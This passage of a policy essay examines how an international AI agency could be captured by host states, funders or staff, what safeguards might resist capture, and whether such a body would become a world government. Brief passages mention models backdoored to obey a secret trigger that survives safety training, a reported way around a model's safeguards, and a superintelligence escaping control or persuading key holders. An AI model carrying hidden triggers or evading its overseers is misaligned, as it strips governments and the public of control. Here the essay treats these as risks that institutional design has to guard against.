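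Other governments could also found a small agency without waiting for either power. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shock of 1973, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 against money laundering. France stayed out of the energy agency until 1992, so a body can start with important members missing. But the United States belonged to both from the beginning, and much of the task force's influence comes from banks' fear of losing access to dollars. Neither is therefore a close precedent for an AI agency without the United States or China.

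The institution's inspectors could still practise in data centres opened by its members. Members could test monitoring equipment there on thousands of chips instead of one, and train people whom both the United States and China might later accept. Sweden did something similar for nuclear testing in 1976, when it proposed an international group of seismologists, who spent two decades designing and testing a worldwide network for detecting underground explosions. The design was ready when governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, although the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it.

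## How host states, funders and staff could capture it

An AI agency would need a building, a budget and staff, whether it was founded by a few middle powers or backed by the United States and China. Whoever provides these may want to influence its findings. An institution is captured when a party it is meant to be independent of controls its judgments.

Governments can influence the institution without capturing it, by voting, lobbying and submitting evidence. Using a veto written into the treaty isn't capture either, even if the veto is a bad design. Likewise, the United States and China would not be capturing the Executive Council in the MIRI agreement by running it, because the draft puts them in charge. A useful test for capture is whether the body would reach a different conclusion if one party lost its power to punish it. For example, a host state has captured the body if the director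 clears a data centre because the host would otherwise cancel her inspectors' visas, rather than because the evidence supports it. Outsiders often can't tell why she cleared it, so even an independent body can lose its authority once people suspect capture.

### Host states

A host state controls an institution's site, its electricity supply and its foreign staff's right to live there. CERN straddles the border between Switzerland and France, and agreements with both countries protect its premises from search. The agreements have worked well, perhaps because neither host has much at stake in the results of physics experiments. But CERN still depends on its hosts for power. It draws up to about 200 MW, most of it from France, which is twice as much as a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws. During the energy crisis of 2022, CERN chose to end its running season two weeks early to ease the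 strain on the grid. A host could also cut the power without CERN's consent.

Refusing visas is an easier way for a host state to influence an institution. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the UN in New York, although its agreement with the UN requires it to admit people on UN business. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva within a few weeks, but an AI institution could not move a large data centre that quickly.

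After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and later decided to let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists from Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory and had to give up any French or Swiss residence permits that depended on their work there. Russians employed by institutes outside Russia could stay. CERN kept its agreement with an international nuclear research institute near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

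The members decided this openly under their own rules, and the two hosts had no more votes than anyone else, so it was not capture. But a joint AI developer with staff from rival states could break up in the same way, over a war that had nothing to do with AI. Unlike the Russian physicists, who took home nothing dangerous, its researchers would take home what they knew about building the most capable systems.

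In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can cut foreigners off from an AI model. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and among its own employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness too narrow to justify a recall. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

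*Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that a ban on foreigners working on such models had already come up in early discussions of the June executive order but never reached a draft.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

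As an American company, Anthropic was never meant to be independent of American law, and the government may have had a good reason to act. But if an international laboratory were based in the United States, a similar order could lock most of its staff out of their model in one evening while the Americans kept working. The host would then control the project without having used force. Even a brief order could have lasting effects, as this one led Anthropic to make promises about models it had not yet released.

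A government can also control what evidence an institution gets. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

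Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the request, while Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister had lobbied for the reversal.

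The restriction was brief and only a request. Washington also had a reasonable worry about sending abroad a model that might be able to break into American computers. But the institute had no right to see the models, so Britain could only ask Washington to reconsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". An international agency would need a right to access models before each release that no host could suspend, and security good enough that no host had a fair reason to try to suspend access.

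### Funders

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and China roughly a fifth. Japan pays about 7%, Germany about 6%, and Britain and France about 4% each. Together, these six countries provide around two-thirds of the budget. A member loses its vote only when it owes two full years of dues, so a large contributor can withhold a lot of money before it faces any penalty. Members also make voluntary contributions and usually choose what those pay for.

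The United States has used its funding as leverage against the IAEA. In September 1982, the year after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the IAEA's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegates walked out, and the United States withheld its payments. It returned the next year, after the Director General had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Inspections carried on as before, but the other members had learned that another such vote might lead the United States to walk out and withhold its payments again.

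Twenty years later, the United States used similar pressure to remove José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Its members had unanimously re-elected him in 2000 for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002 the Bush administration asked him to resign. When he refused, it sought his dismissal, accusing him of bad management and of acting without the members' approval. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors could then have gone to Iraq, which would have weakened the American case for an invasion.

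In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), threatened to stop paying and tried to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani. Its motion against him failed in the 41-member Executive Council in March, with 17 of the 28 votes it needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April 48 of the 145 members, only a third, voted to dismiss Bustani, and the motion passed with 7 votes against and 43 abstentions.

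That July, Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. He argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason for dismissal and that the members had bowed to political pressure, according to *Judgment No. 2232* (reproduced by the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas). The judges ruled for him on 16 July 2003 (Stanič 2004). They reasoned that officials whom the members can dismiss at will are open to political pressure, and they awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages. By then American troops were in Baghdad and his successor had been in office for almost a year.

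Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling protects future directors. A law-journal *Casenote* points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an ordinary employee, so it is unclear how far a court can overrule the members on who holds the post.

A large contributor does not always get its way. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. Almost no other government agreed. The main difference from Bustani's case was that the other members did not give in, and the IAEA's Board reappointed ElBaradei.

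Funders can also leave. The United States stopped paying its 22% share of UNESCO's budget in 2011, when the organisation admitted Palestine as a member, and later withdrew. In January 2026 it left the World Health Organization (WHO), which had already cut its two-year budget by about a fifth, and President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international organisations. Withdrawal does a lot of damage to an organisation but gives the funder little control over it. UNESCO kept Palestine as a member, and a state that has already left has little more to threaten. An AI agency would face more pressure from a funder that kept hinting it might leave than from one that left.

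### Staff

In the 1990s the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, alongside the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States also supplied spy-plane flights and much of the intelligence. UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out what Iraq was hiding. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence officers had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for their own purposes, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and it turned out to be partly right. UNSCOM never went back to Iraq after the air strikes of December 1998.

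The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraqi oil revenue paid for it, so no government could threaten to cut its budget. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but gave them nothing in return. UNMOVIC's reports in early 2003 did not contain the evidence Washington wanted, which suggests that the reforms worked.

In 2026 Iran argued that inspection data would help its enemies choose targets. Grossi denies that the IAEA helped the attackers, and Iran has not proved that it did. But an attacker might get such data without a spy. The IAEA reports its findings to its Board, where the United States has a seat, so the United States would legitimately receive a routine report on where Iran keeps its uranium. An AI agency could reduce this problem by keeping exact locations from its members unless it found a violation,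 but the members would then have to trust the staff much more.

The staff of an AI agency would also have ties to companies, because most people who understand frontier training work for a handful of them. Officials have already moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly led the American AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and has since joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2026). ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) shows that Rishi Sunak, whose government founded its British counterpart, sought approval that year for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA was the committee that advised former British ministers on new jobs.

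Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. He would have recused himself from any ARIA business involving Anthropic. On 4 September 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee asked, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government thought any conflict of interest was too serious to be managed by recusal. By 7 September Clifford had resigned from ARIA, and the Business and Trade Committee asked the government, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), to publish its assessment of the conflict.

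An official who hopes for a much better-paid job at a company may soften a judgment to please it without quite noticing, though none of these cases shows that anyone did. Officials with a conflict of interest can stand aside when it affects only a few decisions, but this would not work well in an agency that supervised perhaps five developers, since nearly every decision about training limits would affect all of them.

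Banning staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave the agency would help, provided the agency paid them in the meantime. If 75 of 500 experts left each year and the agency paid each of them $500,000 for a one-year ban, this would cost about $38 million a year. But the ban might deter some good candidates.

### What a captor would gain

Someone who captured a sole developer would get the most capable AI in the world, and because of the monopoly, no rival would have anything similar. Capturing the IAEA, by contrast, could yield a false report but not a bomb. If a government valued sole control of superintelligence at $10 trillion, a 1% chance of capturing the project would be worth $100 billion to it, more than 30 times what an AI inspectorate might spend in a year.

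Whoever captured the verifier could have rivals' data centres shut down over invented violations, while inspectors overlooked the captor's own training runs. The captor might also learn the secrets of every laboratory the inspectors visited.

Member states can usually recover when an institution is captured. They can dismiss its director, create a replacement, as the Security Council did with UNMOVIC, or ignore it. They might be unable to recover if whoever captured it already controlled a superintelligence.

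A few engineers might also capture a sole developer by secretly training its model to obey them. Researchers have already built models that behave normally until a secret phrase appears in their input, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The members could then fail to control the system even if everyone followed the rules for votes, keys and budgets.

### Which safeguards would work

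Fixed dues are safer than voluntary gifts, because donors cannot attach conditions to them. WHO's members decided in 2022 to raise dues from less than a fifth of its core budget to half by 2030–31. But Bustani's organisation already ran mainly on dues, and he was still removed.

A reserve fund would give an agency more time. A fund holding one year's budget would last four years if a member that paid a quarter of the budget stopped paying. It would last a little over two years if the United States and China together paid 45% and both stopped.

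Independent income would be better still. The European Coal and Steel Community levied coal and steel producers directly, so its High Authority did not have to wait for governments to pay. A levy of 0.5% on what the largest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would fund an AI inspectorate, though governments would still have to make the companies pay it.

Some inspectors may secretly work for somebody else. Mixed teams make a false report less likely, because every member would have to go along with hiding a violation, but they make leaks more likely, because a single member can leak a secret.

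| Inspectors in the team | Chance that all are compromised | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Mixed teams are a good tradeoff for a verifier, as long as inspectors use only the agency's equipment and take away as little information as possible. They may need to know whether a training run stayed below the limit, but not how the developer did it. Researchers at a joint laboratory have to understand the methods to do their jobs, so mixed teams would protect the laboratory much less.

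Spreading the work across several countries limits how many chips any one host can seize. A developer with equal sites in five countries would lose a fifth of its chips if one government took over a site. But that government might also get the whole model, because each site that runs the model normally needs a full copy.

MacAskill proposes splitting the key to an encrypted model among several governments, so that no single government can decrypt it alone. This protects a stored model well, but the chips have to decrypt the model to run it, and a host with physical control of the chips could try to read it then. Some chips keep decrypted data in a protected area, but this may not stop a government with a good laboratory.

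The key holders also have to be independent of one another. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would need five other founders to help unlock the model, but all eight of the other founders have close security ties with the United States, which could pressure several of them at once. If the United States and China both held keys, one side would find it much harder to collect enough of them, but either country could then block the project, as it could with jointly licensed chips.

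An outside audit is useful if it checks judgments as well as accounts. The IAEA's external auditor is normally the national audit office of a member state, which is good at finding missing money but whose job does not include questioning the agency's findings about uranium. The OPCW has a better method for laboratory work. It sends samples to at least two approved laboratories and includes dummy samples whose contents it already knows, so it is likely to catch a careless or dishonest laboratory. An AI agency could ask institutes in rival countries to test the same model, and sometimes give them a model in which it had planted a dangerous ability. These tests would not reveal that a director had chosen not to inspect a suspicious site. To detect that, the auditors would need to see which leads the agency had dropped and why, and staff would need a safe way to complain to them.

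The agency could protect its director by requiring two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting, to approve a dismissal. Under that rule, the United States would have needed 97 votes to dismiss Bustani, but it got 48. A tribunal should also rule before a dismissal takes effect, preferably within weeks rather than the almost 15 months Bustani waited for a ruling.

An agency with its own income, its own keys and a director whom nobody could dismiss would be very hard to capture, but its members would also struggle to correct it if it went wrong without being captured. Members should therefore be able to overrule or dismiss its leaders, but only with a majority so broad that it has to include countries that distrust one another.

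## Whether such a body would be a world government

An AI agency that only a very broad majority could overrule would start to look like a government. Opponents of international control already describe it that way, as President Trump did when he told the UN that he rejected a "globalist scheme". Supporters usually answer that they only want an agency. Asking what powers the body would have is more useful than arguing about the label.

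### A test with four conditions

A world government would meet all of these conditions:

- Compulsory jurisdiction: its decisions bind states whether or not they agreed to them.
- No right to leave: a state cannot end its obligations by withdrawing.
- Its own means of coercion: it has enough force to overcome a member that resists, without borrowing that force from other members.
- Competence over every subject: it may make rules about anything, as most national governments can.

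Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* uses a similar list from the political scientist Alexander Wendt. Wendt's world state has a monopoly on force, sovereignty over all its subjects and the ability to act as a single agent, and its subjects regard its force as legitimate. Legitimacy is better treated separately, though, because a tyranny that everybody hated would still be a government.

| Body | Compulsory jurisdiction | No right to leave | Own means of coercion | Every subject |
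|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | No | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| UN Security Council | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Verifier that secures a halt | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | No | No |
| Sole developer, before superintelligence | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | No | No |
| Sole developer with superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, whatever its charter says |

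The IAEA meets none of the conditions. States choose whether to sign a safeguards agreement, and they can leave the Agency itself, as North Korea did in June 1994.

The European Union's court can overrule a member state and fine it. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to obey an earlier order to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. But member states keep their own police and armies, and the EU treaties leave national security to them. Members also have the right to leave, as Britain did in 2020.

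The Security Council can bind 188 of the UN's 193 members against their will, while the other five have a veto. The UN Charter has no exit clause, though its founders accepted that a state might withdraw in exceptional circumstances. Indonesia withdrew in January 1965 and returned the next year. The Council deals only with peace and security, but it decides for itself what threatens them, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat.

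The last three rows describe bodies strict enough to secure the exit from AI risk, which may be stricter than anything governments would sign. A halt would not last if outsiders could ignore it or members could abandon it. A state could stay out of the MIRI agreement or leave it, but members could still attack that state if it tried to build superintelligence.

### The argument for a power above states

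In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes and borders. A world government would be one kind of singleton, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would be another. A moral code could also qualify if it spread everywhere because its followers treated each other better than they treated outsiders.

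All singletons can solve coordination problems such as arms races, in which every state might prefer to stop but none wants to stop alone. A moral code that acts as a singleton does this without a government. An AI treaty whose members sold chips only to each other would work similarly.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a more urgent reason for world-level power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

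- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
- The world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have proved it.

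The remedy depends on who could cause the damage. If only states could, an effective global authority might forbid the technology and send inspectors. Bostrom suggests that, in the nuclear case, it could also keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the rules. If individuals could cause the damage, every state would need to police its people almost perfectly, and somebody would have to compel any state that refused, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone, with AI checking the recordings. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

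Superintelligence is mainly a problem of states and large companies as long as training it takes thousands of chips, but it would become a problem of individuals if people could one day train it at home. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that only specialists handle the inputs to nuclear technology, whereas ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices. The case for world-level coercion therefore gets stronger as training gets cheaper.

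Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until the danger is obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of talks produced only limited disarmament. But he does not say whether the benefits of stronger global power outweigh the risk of tyranny. His argument supports only the ability to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unsettled. He says that one dominant superpower could in theory provide this, though that arrangement would reassure few other governments.

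In the "AI Leviathan" that Convergence Analysis describes, advanced AI would enforce a monopoly on advanced AI. This is the only proposal that would clearly give an institution enough force to stop a great power. The obvious danger is that the AI itself might pursue bad goals.

Convergence Analysis says a Leviathan is not worth having if the chance that it has bad goals is greater than the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. Suppose those chances are 40% and 30%. By this rule, the Leviathan is not worth having, even though its 60% chance of success is twice the moratorium's. It would be better to compare the two chances of failure and how bad each failure would be. If a moratorium broke down, governments might have time to try something else, but they might have no second chance after building a Leviathan with bad goals.

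### Einstein and Russell on the atomic bomb

Bertrand Russell made the same argument about the atomic bomb in *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), published less than two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima. He proposed an international atomic authority and wanted every existing bomb and bomb factory handed over to it, because "either war or civilization must end".

By December 1947 he thought that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could keep countries from making bombs in wartime. The Spectator (1947) reported a speech in which he dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile and said the inspections in the Lilienthal report might work, but only in peacetime.

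Russell's point about wartime also applies to an AI halt. If the United States and China went to war, inspectors would probably have to leave, and each government would have a strong reason to resume training. A body with authority only over AI would depend on peace between the two countries but have no power to maintain it.

Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war with the Soviet Union from calling for it only if the Soviets refused international controls, and places Russell's early post-war position in the second category. However, a leader who threatens war on that condition has to be ready to carry out the threat if the other side refuses.

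Albert Einstein already wanted a world government in 1945. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes him as saying that war was inevitable as long as there were sovereign nations with great power. He wanted to give the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the UN or the Soviet Union. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found this government and commit all their military strength to it. A newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past adds that, under his plan, Moscow would write the first draft of the constitution because the other two already had the secret.

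In 1947 Einstein wrote that no country should be allowed to secede from a world government after joining, and he accepted that this could lead to civil war. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints the passage. His government would have met the conditions on leaving and coercion but failed the fourth, because in his 1945 article he limited its powers to military matters and intervention where a minority oppressed the majority. He admitted in that article that he feared a tyrannical world government, but he feared another war more.

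### Kant and Caplan on world despotism

Immanuel Kant considered and rejected a single world power in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free states. He admitted that reason pointed towards a world republic, but did not expect states to accept one.

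Kant's claim that distance weakens governments is much less true now that they have aircraft, computers and cameras. This makes his fear of a world despotism more serious, because a modern one might not collapse.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008) that a totalitarian world state could last longer than past totalitarian regimes. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It softened after they died because their successors were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth. One main reason was that senior officials could see richer and freer countries abroad. A regime can close its borders to prevent such comparisons, but it then falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals to fall behind, and its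 officials would have no foreign countries to compare it with.

People also could not emigrate from a world state, so, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues, they could not "vote with their feet" against its policies. Emigration helped end East Germany's dictatorship in 1989, when tens of thousands of people left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia before the Berlin Wall opened that November. But rival states and places of refuge do not always bring down a dictatorship. North Korea's regime has lasted for more than 70 years beside a country that is now far richer and freer.

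Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. The difference between 25% and 0.1% is about the same as the total risk over a thousand years from a 0.03% annual chance of catastrophe. If AI posed a larger risk than that, only a world state could remove it, and the two disasters were equally bad, a world state would be the safer choice on Caplan's numbers.

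Caplan would probably dispute the first two assumptions. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. The second assumption is weaker, because states might be able to remove most of the risk without merging.

A bad world government might also handle AI badly. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Engineers who feared their government might keep quiet about a fault in its most advanced AI.

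### Deudney's alternative to a central state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the world can have security without anarchy or a central state. As Craig explains, Deudney wants states to restrain each other through strong arms control institutions, with power divided so that nobody can command everyone else. Deudney calls this arrangement "negarchy". He argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the military apparatus that makes ordinary states dangerous to their own people.

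His historical example is the United States before 1861, when the states had their own militias and the federal army was small. That arrangement lasted about 70 years and ended in the kind of civil war that Einstein feared. Seventy years is far less than the several centuries of safety that Convergence Analysis asks for, but it might be enough for researchers to find a safe way to build superintelligence.

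Craig objects that the United States would in practice run Deudney's order, so illiberal nuclear powers would reject it. He cites the failure of international atomic control in 1946, when the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was inadequate and Stalin worried about who would run the new institutions. Craig concludes that only an authoritative world state could solve the nuclear problem for good. But he says states will not accept a world government that one of them dominates, so his solution faces the same obstacle as Deudney's.

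Later treaties suggest that mutual restraint can work for some weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors live outside their missile factories without any authority above the two governments, partly because each kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI halt would have a similar advantage, because Washington and Beijing would both keep their armed forces and neither would have to give up a superintelligence it already had. A halt would be much harder to maintain if either government believed that a few months of secret training would give it control of the world.

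### A halt without a world government

An agency that found violations could secure a halt without meeting the test for a world government, provided that the United States and China both enforced the rules. Countries would still set their own taxes, run their own courts and compete with each other, and refugees could still flee from one to another. Caplan's 0.1% therefore seems a better guide than his 25% to the risk of a world tyranny in this case.

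A smaller country such as Brazil might see things differently, because it could be bound by a rule that it had no vote on and could not escape, and that foreign aircraft might enforce. Washington and Beijing would effectively be governing Brazil on this one subject. That would be a real loss of independence, though a much smaller one than under a world government.

A bigger danger is that the verifier's work could expand without any change in its mandate. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezer, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their life. That choice is fairly easy when inspections cover only data centres, because very few people own one. It would be much harder if the agency had to monitor every home computer. The agency would then have built much of what a police state needs, even though it still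 dealt only with AI.

### A developer stronger than its charter

A sole developer would look much like a verifier until it built a superintelligence. It would have a laboratory, a legal monopoly and member states to enforce that monopoly. If it then built a superintelligence that it could control, the system would be better than any government's staff at military planning, hacking and persuasion. The developer could then meet all four conditions without any change to its charter.

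The members might still be able to vote on what the system did, and a well-run developer might obey them, but they could no longer force the developer to. If the developer lost control of the system, nobody could force the system to do anything. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might limit itself to guaranteeing security and stay almost invisible in daily life. That would be a good outcome, but it would depend on the system's goals and on whoever gave it instructions.

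Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so. A treaty that banned every other developer would remove much of this protection.

An AI system could also solve the problem of succession, which most often weakened totalitarian regimes, because it need not age or hand over power. A committee that wanted to rule indefinitely could rely on a system that stayed loyal.

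### Sunset clauses, divided control and narrow competence

A sunset clause ends a body's powers on a fixed date unless its members renew them, but it works only while someone else is strong enough to enforce it. The European Coal and Steel Community's 50-year treaty expired in 2002, though its work passed to a larger European body. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and this worked for centuries, until Sulla captured Rome with his army and became dictator without a time limit.

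A verifier would meet this condition, because the member states would keep their armies. Giving the body a shorter life would also reduce the danger. If a body had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming tyrannical, the total risk would be about 14% over 30 years and 39% over a century. But if the whole halt expired on a fixed date, the race could restart while superintelligence was still dangerous. It would be better to keep the ban and let only the most intrusive powers, such as searches of private homes, lapse unless a broad majority renewed them. The members would then have to accept weaker enforcement whenever they failed to agree on renewal.

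An institution that was the sole developer of AI and had superintelligence might ignore the date its mandate expired. Its members would need to make the mandate expire earlier, for example by requiring new permission before each more capable training run.

Divided control is closest to what Deudney has in mind. Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system so that it runs only with the permission of several independent parties and shows officials only the information they need. He thinks such a system could be somewhat resistant to abuse, but says the likelihood of achieving this in practice needs further study. A verifier could apply the idea by using equipment that reports only whether a cluster has exceeded the training limit. Splitting control of a superintelligence is harder. Several governments could hold the keys to its computers, but they would lose control if it escaped or persuaded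 enough of the key holders.

A narrow mandate is a useful limit on a verification agency if the rules are specific. A charter could let the agency stop training runs above a stated size and forbid it to use its data for taxation, policing or trade disputes. Bostrom's argument requires no broader powers than these. But narrow bodies can still gain wide influence. Caplan gives the example of a world environmental agency, which would have to run much of its members' domestic policy to achieve its goals. An AI agency could have similar influence if factories, hospitals and armies depended on systems it had to approve.

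Restricting a sole developer's mandate to AI would do little to limit its power, because a superintelligence could affect almost anything. Its charter could instead bar it from building any system its members could not shut down. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence can be shut down, so for now the developer could not build one.
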